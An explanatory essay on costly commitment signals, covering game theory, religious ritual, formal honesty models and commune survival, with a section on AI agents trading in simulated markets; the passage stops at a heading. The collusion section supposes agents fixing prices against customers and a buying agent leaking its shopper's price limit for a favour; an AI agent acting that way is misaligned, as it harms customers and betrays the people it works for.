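# Costly commitment signals and cooperation among AI agents

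## What a costly commitment signal is

A costly commitment signal is a sacrifice that makes a promise to cooperate believable. It works when the sacrifice would not be worth making for someone who meant to break the promise. Economists have used the idea to explain why job applicants earn difficult degrees, and biologists have used it to explain why some birds grow tails that make flying harder. Anthropologists later applied it to religious practices such as fasting, skin piercing and giving away livestock. The newest possible application is to AI agents that bargain and trade for their owners and must judge whether to trust a stranger's promises.

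Nobody can observe willingness to cooperate directly, and people can fake it with words that take fairly little effort, as Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022) note in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*.

### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table gives the first player's points, then the second's.

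| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting scores more either way, and both players can see this, so both defect and get 1 point when they could have had 3. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, call these numbers the "conventional values". The political scientist Robert Axelrod used them around 1980 in a tournament in which computer programs played each other in games of 200 rounds. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

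The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Four players each receive $10 and can put any part of it into a common pool. The organiser doubles the pool and divides it equally among the four, regardless of what each put in. Each dollar contributed becomes two dollars, and every player, including the contributor, gets 50 cents. The group as a whole gains a dollar, but the contributor loses 50 cents.

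If all four players put in everything, each ends with $20. If one holds back, the other three put in $30, which doubles to $60 and is split four ways. The three contributors end with $15 each, while the fourth player also keeps the original $10 and ends with $25. The fourth player is a free-rider, someone who benefits from a group's cooperation without contributing. If all four hold back to get the higher payoff, the pool stays empty and each keeps only the original $10.

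Lang and colleagues had Czech students play the same game, with four players and a doubled pool, and sorted them into those who always free-ride, those who cooperate until the temptation grows too large, and those who cooperate. Cooperators will often contribute if the others do, so they have good reason to look for groups of similar people. Researchers call it assortment when cooperators end up together, which requires them to recognise one another.

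### Why a promise is often worth little

The obvious way for an agent to be recognised is to say what it is. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and binds no one. Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can carry a good deal of information. In their example, a firm called Rayco has a demanding job and an easy job to fill, and does not know whether its new hire, Sally, has high or low ability. If an able Sally would find the easy job boring and a less able Sally would find the demanding one stressful, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so Rayco can believe what she tells it.

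If the demanding job pays better and Rayco has trouble monitoring performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

A promise to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma resembles the second case. If the promise persuades the other side to cooperate, a player who intends to cooperate gets 3 instead of 0, and a player who intends to defect gets 5 instead of 1. Both want the other side's trust, and the defector gains slightly more from it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states the general result that when the speaker always wants the same response from the listener, talk is uninformative in every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of play in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy.

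When interests partly overlap, vague statements can be credible even though precise ones cannot. Farrell and Rabin also concede that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Cheap talk is therefore probably more informative among humans than the payoffs alone imply, and a costly signal has to be judged by what it adds to cheap talk.

A costly signal is an observable act whose cost makes it informative about something hidden, here the intention to cooperate. Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022), in *Explaining costly religious practices*, give the example of a job applicant who has finished a difficult degree while holding a full-time job. This is hard for anyone but much easier for a diligent person, so it is better evidence of diligence than saying "I will work hard". Ideally, the result is separation, in which committed members send the signal and free-riders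 do not.

It is harder for a costly signal to reliably show a person's intentions than their diligence. A barn swallow's long tail feathers handicap its flight, and a weak bird cannot easily bear that handicap. Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* that nothing comparable stops a free-rider from joining a painful procession and exploiting the other participants afterwards. Whether the pain deters free-riders depends on what they and sincere participants each expect to gain, and on how long the relationship lasts.

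### Burned costs, deposits and binding programs

Three quite different arrangements tend to go under the heading of "putting something at stake".

A burned cost is a sacrifice the signaller can't recover, whatever they do next. Someone who flies across the country for a first date has spent the fare however the date goes. Lang and colleagues used a pure burned cost in their experiment. Students could join a group whose members gave up 15% of their money before every round, and the instructions stated that no one would benefit from the sacrifice.

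A deposit is something of value that its owner hands over in advance, gets back after good conduct and loses after detected misconduct. Tenants, for example, pay deposits to landlords.

The third arrangement is a program that binds its own future actions. A vending machine is a simple example. Its mechanism carries out the owner's promise to exchange a drink for a coin, and nobody reconsiders the promise after the customer inserts the coin.

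The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. Suppose both players burn 3 points before they choose. Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 3 − 3 = 0 and defecting yields 5 − 3 = 2, so defecting is still better by 2 points. Suppose instead that both players deposit 3 points with a referee, who returns them to anyone who cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − 3 = 2, which is worse than the 3 for cooperating. Defecting against a defector yields 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than the 0 for cooperating. Any deposit above 2 points makes cooperating the better choice in both cases, provided that the referee notices every defection and handles the deposits honestly.

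The deposit is therefore a commitment device, meaning an arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible or unprofitable. The burned cost is not one, because it leaves the temptation to break the promise unchanged and can only reveal something about the person who paid it. (A deposit may also reveal something, since a tenant who plans to wreck the flat will be reluctant to pay one.) *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists escrow and smart contracts among the commitment devices that software could use. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger. One party writes a payment rule into the contract, and the other can read the rule before acting. Many agreements depend on facts about the physical world, though, and the program then needs a reliable source for those facts.

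Students of international politics have a similar pair of terms, "sinking costs" and "tying hands". Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits James Fearon with separating the two in 1997; before then, writers had often confused signalling with commitment. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) tested both in experiments, along with two other mechanisms, and found that each of the four could improve credibility when the costs were high. But *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the mainstream literature's examples of states sinking costs and found almost no clear-cut cases.

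### Why researchers study religious ritual

The usual examples of costly commitment signals come from religion. Brusse and colleagues contrast ritual with two sorts of burdensome behaviour that are easier to explain. Thatching a roof keeps a person warmer in winter, and volunteering to fight may help to secure something for the whole group. Walking over hot coals appears to bring neither kind of benefit, yet people in many places do such things.

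The Thaipusam Kavadi, a Tamil Hindu ritual that Kundtová Klocová and colleagues studied in Mauritius, shows how costly a religious signal can be. Participants prepare for ten days with vegetarian fasting, abstinence and prayer. They then carry or drag portable altars, which often weigh more than 50 kg, through a procession lasting hours. Many have hooks, spikes or rods through their skin, and some pull the altar by the hooks. Most religious costs are much milder. A long weekly service takes up time that a member could spend earning money, and a dress rule makes its wearer conspicuous among outsiders every day. These milder costs also often bring no evident material return.

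Ritual is attractive as evidence because its ordinary benefits don't make up for its burdens. If they did, opportunists would have reason to take part too, and an observer could not tell them from committed members. Ritual is also public, so other members can see who took part, and its severity varies greatly between groups, which allows comparison. *Religion and Morality* (McKay and Whitehouse, 2014) describes the theory's central claim as the view that ritual is a hard-to-fake index of commitment to the group. It adds that such an index would have mattered most once societies grew large and people had to deal with strangers whose histories they did not know.

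The evidence is still hard to interpret because participants have their own reasons for taking part. Many carry a kavadi because they have made a vow to the god Murugan and hope for a cure, or are grateful for one. Lang and colleagues argue that field research in general has this problem, since vows, relief from anxiety and hopes of better health are mixed with any signalling. They therefore studied the question in a laboratory with a mostly secular group of students.

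### AI agents as strangers

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions with little supervision. Today, agents are usually built on large language models. Chan and colleagues distinguish agents from chatbots, which interact only with their users, and from traditional software, which cannot adapt to loosely worded instructions. OpenAI's Operator, an early example, used a web browser to compare and buy products.

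Agents also deal with other agents, and companies have built protocols for this. Google's A2A protocol carries messages between them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists others by purpose. x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent pay for things. ERC-8004, a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, addresses whether an agent is who it claims to be and has behaved well, which a worshipper's neighbours might also want to know about the worshipper.

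Much of the detailed observation comes from simulated markets. In *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a shopper tells a buying agent to pay at most $100 for a grinder, and a seller tells a merchant agent to accept no less than $90. Neither agent knows the other's limit. Any price in between suits both sides, but each does better by misstating its limit. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) examines whether language in such negotiations creates value or degrades into cheap talk. In *Diagon* (2026), agents buy and sell work such as coding and data analysis, and the buyer may be unsure of its quality. *BazaarBench* (2026) compares agents' claims with records of who owns an item, what condition it is in and what commitments already exist. Such records can expose a false claim without any signal, but promises about future conduct are harder to check.

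### When cooperation is collusion

In both games above, cooperation means giving up a private gain so that the group as a whole does better. This definition doesn't depend on what happens to anyone outside the group, so it includes collusion, which is cooperation among agents at the expense of outsiders or of the people the agents work for.

The same act can be both cooperation and collusion. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are merchant agents, each point is worth $1,000 of profit, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. If both undercut, they earn $1,000 each. If both keep prices high, they earn $3,000 each, a combined gain of $4,000. For the merchants alone, this is successful cooperation. But if the extra money comes from customers, the customers lose $4,000 and there is no net gain. An agent can also collude against its own side. A buying agent that revealed its shopper's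 $100 limit to the merchant's agent in return for a favour would be cooperating with that agent at the shopper's expense.

A signal that helps honest partners find each other will work just as well for members of a price-fixing ring. Chan and colleagues worry that commitment devices could improve cooperation between agents at the expense of those outside the coalition, such as people less able to use the technology. McKay and Whitehouse make much the same point about religion, where behaviour that furthers one group's interests can be aggressive or even murderous towards another.

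### Sorting people or changing them

If group members who bear a heavy cost cooperate more, there are at least two possible explanations, which Brusse and colleagues illustrate with the church collection plate. On the signalling account, people who care about the congregation find its goodwill worth the money, while less committed people do not. The collection sorts people by commitment without changing how committed they are. On the other account, the gift is a credibility-enhancing display, an act that persuades observers that the actor holds a belief and so helps the belief spread. For example, someone who eats a blue mushroom is more convincing about its safety than someone who only recommends it. In the same way, seeing others give leads more onlookers to believe and to give.

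The two effects can occur together, and a correlation between ritual and generosity is not enough to distinguish them. So the first question is whether the cost sorts people or changes them.

The second question is whether either effect carries over to software. Sorting requires agents that differ in some hidden way, and the difference may lie less in the program than in its owner's instructions. Changing requires observers that learn from what they see. Also, when an agent burns money, the loss falls on its owner rather than on the agent, whereas a worshipper who fasts bears the hunger personally.

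## Formal models of when a cost keeps a signal honest

A sacrifice sorts people only if it is the right size. Suppose a group admits anyone who burns an amount C. Let M be what a committed member gains from belonging, and F what a free-rider gains from getting in. The member pays as long as M is more than C, and the free-rider stays away as long as F is less than C. So only the committed pay when

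F < C < M

This is the separation condition, and no value of C satisfies it unless M is larger than F. So a group in which cheating is worth more than belonging can't protect itself by raising the cost of entry.

### A worked example

The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can illustrate the condition. An outsider gets 1 per round, the payoff for mutual defection. Members cooperate with anyone who has paid to join and expel anyone who defects.

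A cooperating member gets 3 per round, which is 2 more than an outsider gets. If members stay for five rounds on average, membership is worth 5 × 2 = 10. A visitor who joins, cheats once and leaves gets 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4. Any joining cost between 4 and 10 therefore deters the visitor but not the cooperating member.

| Cost of joining | Member's net gain | Visitor's net gain | Who pays |
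|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | Both |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | Members only |
| 9 | 1 | −5 | Members only |
| 12 | −2 | −8 | Nobody |

The 7 in the top row is too high because it is calculated as if members never meet a visitor. Suppose there are plenty of visitors and everyone meets a new partner each round. At a cost of 3, visitors keep joining until they make up a quarter of everyone's partners. At that point a visitor's gain has dropped from 4 to 3, which only covers the cost of joining. A member now gets nothing in one round out of four, so belonging is worth 6.25 instead of 10. Subtracting the cost of 3 leaves the member with 3.25, so members are worse off than when joining costs 5 and they keep 5. If the cost falls below about 1.8, so many visitors join that members do better to leave.

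If the cost is above 10, nobody pays it, and the group loses its cooperators as well as its cheats. Costs near the top of the range also deter some sincere members, because they don't all expect to stay equally long. Each round is worth 2, so a cost of 5 is worth paying for members who expect to stay more than two and a half rounds, but a cost of 9 only for those who expect to stay more than four and a half. The group does best with a cost just above 4, which leaves the average member with a net gain of almost 6.

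Expected length of stay also explains why the visitor cheats. Someone who expects to stay T rounds gains 2T by cooperating throughout and 4 by cheating at once, so cheating is better only for people who expect to stay fewer than two rounds. A member with an 80% chance of another round after each one always expects five more rounds, however long they have already stayed, so cheating is never better for them.

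This changes if everyone knows that the game ends after round five. A cheat can then cooperate for four rounds and defect in the fifth, earning 4 × 2 + 4 = 12. A loyal member earns only 10, so a cheat will accept any cost that a loyal member will. If all the players reason this way, they expect defection in round five, so nobody has a reason to protect their good standing in round four, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Belonging is then worth nothing, so nobody will accept a cost to join.

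The visitor's gain of 4 also depends on how much damage a visitor can do before expulsion. Cheating in two rounds brings in 8. Cheating three members at once brings in 12, and again no cost works. This might be easier for a program that can run many copies of itself than for a person. Coming back under a new name doesn't help if the visitor must bear the cost of 5 again for each gain of 4.

### Students, birds and foraging bands

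In the worked example, everyone bears the same cost but benefits differently. A signal can also stay honest because it costs some people more than others. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) gives an animal example of each kind. A good fighter is less likely to get hurt in any given fight, so picking fights is a low-risk way to show strength only for the strong. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a sated one, so begging may be worth the effort only for the hungry.

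The economic version goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In the standard form of the model, which *Signaling to Experts* takes as its starting point, education is pure waste and is more costly for less productive workers. Suppose an employer would pay 2 for a productive worker and 1 for a less productive one, but can't tell them apart. A year of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and a less productive worker 1. If the employer pays 2 only to people with a year and a half of education, a productive worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn the same extra 1, so they don't get the education. Any requirement between one and two years has this effect.

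The education requirement makes nobody in this example better off. If half the workers are productive, an employer who knew nothing about them could pay everyone 1.5. With the requirement, less productive workers get 1 and productive workers get 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. David Autor concludes more generally in his MIT lecture notes that people may profit from disclosing information even when its value to society is less than the cost of conveying it. Signalling is more beneficial in the case of group membership because the sorting makes cooperation possible. In the worked example, members end up 5 ahead of outsiders even after subtracting the cost of the signal.

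In 1990 the biologist Alan Grafen published a model for animals whose quality varies continuously. For example, natural selection favours the tail length that suits a male bird's condition. A longer tail wins him more matings but lowers his chance of survival, though less so if he is strong. The best length is the one at which any further growth would reduce his survival enough to cancel the gain in matings. Strong males reach that point at a longer length, so tail length ranks males by strength. Females must also interpret tail length in the way that serves them best. The model is hard to solve because each sex's best strategy depends on the other's.

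Many biologists took Grafen's result as proof of the handicap principle, Amotz Zahavi's older idea that signals are honest because they are wasteful. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, object that Grafen's result and the handicap principle are quite different. Honesty in Grafen's model depends on how much more an extra bit of signal costs a weak male than a strong one, not on the total cost.

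Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, applied the idea to groups of 10 to 100 people, about the size of a foraging band. Any member can provide something useful to all the others, such as shared meat, at a cost of c for a high-quality member and a larger cost, c′, for a low-quality one. Nobody repays the favour, so it isn't worth doing on its own. But each member picks an ally and prefers a high-quality one, and a member gains s each time someone picks them.

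Let p be the share of high-quality members. If only they provide the benefit, everyone picks an ally from among them, and each provider gets 1/p allies on average. Providing is therefore worth s/p, and honest signalling is stable when

c < s/p < c′

so long as watching for the signal is cheap. Take a group of 20 with s = 2, c = 4 and c′ = 10. If five members are of high quality, each gets four allies and gains 8. That is worth a cost of 4 but not a cost of 10, so only the high-quality members provide. If twelve are of high quality, each gains only about 3.3 and stops providing. If just two are, being taken for one of them is worth 20, and low-quality members start providing as well. With these numbers the signal works only when between a fifth and a half of the group is of high quality. Grafen's model had no such limit.

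When the signal works, high-quality members do better than the rest. If children inherit quality, the share of high-quality members, p, rises until signalling no longer benefits them. Gintis and colleagues show that p can settle below that level if enough high-quality parents have low-quality children.

Gintis and colleagues also found that never signalling is stable whenever the signal is costly, because a lone provider gains nothing while nobody is watching. A group can therefore fail to adopt a signal that would benefit it. The signal also does not have to help anyone. Destroying property, as some Kwakiutl chiefs did at competitive feasts, can show quality just as sharing it can. They still expect helpful signals to prevail in many cases, since people prefer allies whose generosity may extend to them, and free food draws a larger audience.

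### Why the signal might pay only for the committed

In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich objected that signalling explanations of religion require rituals to cost unbelievers significantly more than believers, although the physical burden is the same for both. Hunting is easier for a good hunter, but it is less obvious that fasting is easier for someone who means to keep a promise than for someone who means to break it. Brusse and colleagues reply that the costs can be equal if the benefits differ, and theorists have proposed several reasons why the benefits might differ.

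In *Honest signaling of cooperative intentions*, Roberts (2020) used game theory and evolutionary simulation to show that building a generous reputation can benefit cooperators but not defectors, because only cooperators invest for the long term. Likewise, in the worked example, the visitor has one round to recover the 5 and the member has five. Lang and colleagues require a cost that nobody can recover in the first interaction. The mechanism works only if relationships last and people stop dealing with a defector. Roberts modelled general helpfulness, and Lang and colleagues add that ritual may be a more specific signal, aimed at the rules a particular group wants its members to follow.

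Sosis (2003) argued in *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?* that believers and outsiders perceive the cost of a ritual differently, building on William Irons's theory that religious behaviour is a hard-to-fake sign of commitment. Someone who grew up in a faith may hardly count a day of prayer as a loss, while an outsider thinks of what else they could have done that day. Lang and colleagues note that this difference could keep a signal honest even among people who meet only once. In a single round, a cooperator gains 2 and a cheat gains 4, so a cost that feels the same to both cannot deter the cheat without also deterring the cooperator. A ritual that feels like a cost of 1 to the believer and 5 to the outsider would deter only the outsider.

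The explanation depends on evidence that this large gap in perception exists. Brusse and colleagues warn that it is easy to argue in a circle. If people always do what seems worthwhile to them, then those who perform a ritual must find it worthwhile and those who don't must not, whether or not the ritual signals anything. To test the idea, a researcher has to learn what the ritual would cost people who do not perform it. Biologists did the equivalent by attaching long tail feathers to short-tailed birds. Nobody has done quite the same with worshippers, although Lang and colleagues asked participants whether the cost seemed too high.

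In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) treated religion as a club good, something that members produce together and that gets better for each of them as the others take part. Carvalho (2015), in *Sacrifice and Sorting in Clubs*, identifies two effects of sacrifice in this theory. Strict rules screen out people who would free-ride, and they act like a tax on outside activities, so members put more of their time and money into the group.

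An example shows both effects. Suppose an evening at the congregation is worth 2 to the member who attends and another 3 in total to everyone else, while an evening out is worth 4. Each member goes out and gets 4, although they would each get 2 + 3 = 5 if they all attended. Now the congregation requires dress so conspicuous that an evening out is worth nothing to members. Everyone attends and gets 5, so the rule makes members better off even though all it does directly is remove the value of going out. The rule also deters a free-rider who would join for the benefits and never attend. Without the rule, the free-rider would get 3 from the others' attendance plus 4 from going out. With it, they would get only the 3, which is less than the 4 they would get by never joining.

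A burned cost has no further effect once a member has incurred it, whereas Iannaccone's prohibitions keep affecting what members do every week. So if strict groups cooperate more, the reason may be that the rules leave members with little to do outside the group.

Carvalho's own model adds a further complication, because in it the cost sorts people by traits that have nothing to do with free-riding. There are two clubs, one for a minority and one for a majority, who might differ in their taste in music. Everyone prefers their own kind. But people contribute more in small clubs, which makes the minority's club attractive to the majority as well. The minority can keep its club to itself by charging a cost of at least

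c = ln(n₁ + 1) − ln(n₂) + n₂ − (n₁ + 1) − α

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the minority and the majority, and α measures how much people care about being with their own kind. With five people in the minority, ten in the majority and α = 1, the cost has to be about 2.5. With only four in the minority it rises to about 3.3. Small and unusual groups should therefore demand the most, even if none of their applicants would have free-ridden any more than the others. It follows that a demanding group whose members are all alike hasn't necessarily kept out any cheats.

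### Whether the cost has to be wasted

The members in the worked example burn half of what they gain. Számadó and colleagues argue that honesty doesn't require this, and their proof is fairly short. A signaller of quality q asks for an amount z of something, such as food, and the receiver would like to give a signaller of that quality exactly z*. The signaller's benefit B(z) keeps rising beyond z*, so there is a temptation to exaggerate. The proof looks for every trade-off T that removes the temptation when added to B. Near z* they all have the form

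T = D(q) − B′(z*)(z − z*) − (½B″(z*) + ε)(z − z*)² + …

with ε greater than zero. Adding this to the benefit cancels the terms that reward exaggeration and leaves, approximately,

B(z*) + D(q) − ε(z − z*)²

This is largest at z = z*, so the signaller does best by asking for the right amount. D(q) is the part of the trade-off that an honest signaller bears. It shifts the total up or down without moving the peak, so it can be a cost, zero or a benefit. The last term, the loss from asking for anything other than z*, keeps the signaller honest.

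Gintis and colleagues had already found that c can be zero or negative in their model as long as c′ is high enough. Cronk (2005) makes the same point about human signals and adds that some of signallers' costs do nothing to ensure honesty. Brusse and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo. It has almost no cost for a loyal member, but a rival gang may kill a wearer who tries to switch sides. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (2024) reports a simulation in which cooperating microbes produce a basic signal at no cost, while liars bear a cost to imitate it. Liars appeared only when the costs of signalling and responding were both very low, and even then they were extremely rare.

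Honest signals therefore don't have to be wasteful. The separation condition still applies, because it concerns the cost to a would-be cheat. Honest members must bear a cost too only when the group can't impose it on cheats alone. This often seems to be the case with ritual, since fasting is no harder for someone who will later break a promise than for someone who will keep it. A group that could reliably catch cheats and penalize only them, as the holder of a deposit does, would have less need for its loyal members to waste resources.

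A costly signal may also produce something useful. Lie-Panis and Hilbe, in *Cooperation investments*, model people who prepare for cooperation, for instance by training for a job or learning a community's language. An actor meets a series of partners, and each partner decides whether to trust the actor. Being trusted is worth 1 to the actor, who then either reciprocates or cheats. An actor who cheats loses the trust of later partners. Patient actors value the next round at 75% of the present one and impatient actors at 25%. Reciprocating costs 0.9 at first, but even a patient actor values the next partner's trust at only 0.75, so everyone cheats.

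Actors can, however, pay an amount k in advance to bring the cost of reciprocating down to 0.5 for good. A patient actor will then reciprocate, while an impatient one still won't, because 0.5 is more than 0.25. If partners can see who has made the investment, it separates the two when

0.25 < k ≤ 1.5

The lower limit is what an impatient actor expects to gain from cheating the first partner. The upper limit is the present value of all the cooperation a patient actor can expect. These limits correspond to the 4 and the 10 in the worked example. When k is 0.25 or less, impatient actors invest too, so investing doesn't distinguish patient actors from impatient ones.

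This investment can be useful and still work as a signal because, unlike a ritual with a free lunch, it wouldn't attract opportunists. It lowers the cost of reciprocating, which is worth nothing to a person who never reciprocates. Lie-Panis and Hilbe suggest that hazing and religious prohibitions might work partly in this way, by testing newcomers and also teaching them the group's norms.

Their simulations are less encouraging than the equations. Fifty actors and fifty partners copied whichever strategies did well. Cooperation arose over a much wider range of costs when partners could see investments than when they couldn't, but only at moderate rates, and it died out before the costs reached their theoretical limits. Where conditions were easy, cooperation was more common when investments were hidden.

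### Belief as a rival explanation

Henrich offered credibility-enhancing displays as a more promising explanation of the same rites. In his model, as Brusse and colleagues describe it, learners tend to adopt common beliefs and practices, and they copy people who look successful. They take a belief more seriously when the person who professes it also acts on it. Once they hold a belief that justifies a practice, the practice seems less costly to them.

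If the practice isn't too costly to begin with, these tendencies lead a population to a state where either everyone holds the belief and follows the practice or nobody does. Once enough people have taken up both, the rest follow. The practice doesn't have to benefit anyone, so a harmful one can become universal.

Brusse and colleagues think signalling theory and Henrich's model can both be right, because a ritual can sort people and win converts at the same time. But the two differ in what they predict about cooperation. If a ritual works as a signal, people who perform it should be more cooperative than people who don't. Henrich's model predicts this only if one adds that the belief itself makes people cooperate, as belief in a god who punishes cheats might. A link between ritual and cooperation therefore supports signalling more directly. A costly practice that spreads without affecting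 how people deal with one another would favour Henrich's model, and Brusse and colleagues suggest looking for one among habits of diet, hygiene or sleep.

A ritual's survival alone is weak evidence for either theory. People may refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't performed it, which gives cooperators and cheats the same reason to perform it. When both do, the ritual can't be used to tell them apart. Brusse and colleagues consider this state less stable than separation, because people would lose nothing by ignoring the signal, but it can last until someone starts ignoring it.

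Henrich also claimed that no model showed how signalling could solve a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. Brusse and colleagues dispute this and cite work on signalling in public goods problems. The model of Gintis and colleagues is itself a public goods game with many players, but the signal in it is the contribution, which reveals ability. This is quite different from a ritual that reveals an intention to contribute later.

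### Signals that wear out

Signalling models usually assume a hidden difference between people that the signal's cost reveals. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) does not assume one. It extends a simulation from *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* (Salahshour, 2019), in which signals have no fixed meaning and need not reveal anything about the sender.

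The main version has 1,800 agents and 100 possible signals, each with a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5. Each agent inherits a tendency to send certain signals and a list of which signals to cooperate with. In each generation, the agents form random pairs, exchange signals and play once. Agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring. Signalling tendencies and response lists each mutate in about one offspring in a thousand. The simulation ran for 100,000 generations in each of three games.

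| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect | Cooperation that evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Partial |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | Partial |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Nearly complete |

In the snowdrift game, a player facing a defector does better by cooperating than by defecting. In the stag hunt, a player does best by making the same choice as the other player.

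Cooperation was only partial in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Defection remained more common than cooperation, and in most pairs one agent cooperated while the other defected; mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. A signal that happened to elicit cooperation benefited its senders, so it spread. Agents then began to send it and defect, which made it unwise to cooperate with its senders, and other signals replaced it. A signal's frequency depended more on its net payoff than on its cost. In the stag hunt, agents had little to gain from exploiting a cooperator, and the population settled on a few low-cost signals.

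The costs in this simulation are far too low for separation. Eliciting cooperation raises a defector's payoff from 1 to 5, a gain of 4, while the most costly signal costs only 0.5. The results therefore show what can happen when a group's signals cost too little to keep exploiters out. Some cooperation survives, but only because the signals keep changing.

A simple calculation explains the difference between the games. If a partner's signal doesn't predict how that partner will act, and a share x of agents cooperate, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is −1 − x in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 − 3x in the snowdrift game and 3x − 1 in the stag hunt. Cooperating is therefore better than defecting in the snowdrift game when less than a third of the population cooperates, in the stag hunt when more than a third does, and never in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation should then disappear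 in the prisoner's dilemma, but it didn't in the simulation.

Abolhasani and colleagues attribute this to new signals, which are briefly protected before defectors converge on them. When they added a bonus for rare signals to the equations, partial cooperation returned. They set the bonus separately for each game, and it had to be several times larger in the prisoner's dilemma than in the others. The calculation therefore shows that temporary protection would be enough to explain the result, but it doesn't derive that protection from the agents' behaviour.

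In another version, 1,600 agents sat on a grid, played only with their four neighbours and competed locally to reproduce. This also made mutual cooperation more common in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, because neighbours tended to treat the same signals as a reason to cooperate. Earlier research without signals had found that a grid often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game.

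Abolhasani and colleagues think their account fits badges, styles and ritual displays that have little connection to any lasting quality of the people who use them. Older signalling theories better suit stable differences between people. If their account is right, badges and similar markers should lose their value once enough people have imitated them. Testing this would require records of how markers spread and decline.

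## Historical records of religious groups that lasted, declined or turned on outsiders

### Communes in nineteenth-century America

Members of nineteenth-century communes in the United States shared work and property, so anyone could live off the others' labour. Some communes were religious and others followed a secular plan for a better society. The religious ones tended to last much longer. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a count of 143 communes between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious ones, 63% survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones.

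Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested whether costly rules could explain the difference. They collected records of what 83 communes required of their members and counted the requirements in each. These included fasts and food taboos, limits on possessions, and rules about marriage, sex and contact with outsiders. The religious communes imposed more than twice as many as the secular ones. Among the religious communes, the more demanding ones lasted longer, even after Sosis and Bressler allowed for size, income and founding date. Among the secular communes, the number of requirements did not predict survival. (A count is a crude measure, since giving up sex is a greater sacrifice than giving up coffee.)

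Sosis and Bressler found that having more requirements went with longer survival only in religious communes. Once they took the number of requirements into account, having a religion no longer predicted survival by itself. But the number of requirements alone can't explain why religious communes lasted longer, because secular communes with more requirements should then have lasted longer too. Signalling theory needs some addition to explain this difference, since nothing in the separation condition depends on belief in a god.

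*Religious costly signal induces more trustworthiness than secular costly signal* (Chvaja, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why costly requirements might work better in religious groups than in secular ones. First, believers often think that the god who demands a ritual also demands honesty, so performing the ritual is evidence that someone accepts both demands. Second, nobody can check the beliefs behind a religious ritual, whereas a member of a commune that bans meat for health reasons can ask for proof that meat is unhealthy. Third, believers may expect their god to notice and punish cheating that no other member would see. The third reason has little to do with signalling, because fear of divine punishment would make members cooperate whether or not the ritual had kept anyone out.

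Bader and colleagues describe another explanation, from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. People join a secular commune for a better life on earth, and after a few years they can see whether they have one. The main reward a religious commune promises comes after death, so disappointment now is less of a reason to leave. Religious doctrine also gives leaders a basis for their authority, whereas secular communes often broke up over internal quarrels. In terms of the separation condition, the promise of heaven makes membership worth more to believers, so a religious commune can ask more of its sincere members before they leave.

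Causation could also run the other way. Chvaja and colleagues point out that Sosis and Bressler did not test its direction. A commune whose members were already devoted could add rules without losing anybody, and a commune that lasted fifty years had more time to accumulate rules and write them down.

The survival advantage of religion is harder to find in modern communes. Bader and colleagues used two directories of American communes, from 1995 and 2000, and established what had happened to 454 of them. Over the five years, 86% of the religious communes and 78% of the others survived. Among the 233 communes with full data, size, age and land ownership all predicted survival. Owning the land multiplied the odds of survival by about 2.5. Once the researchers controlled for these factors, neither religion nor a joining fee reliably predicted survival.

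This is weaker evidence against costly signalling than it looks. Communes with a joining fee had roughly double the odds of survival, but only 85 communes in the whole sample had disbanded, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Communes also normally keep these fees, so the money is not destroyed. If religion helps communes last, it is part of why old communes are old, so controlling for age can hide its effect. The directories also left out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the most demanding communities in the country.

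### Strict churches

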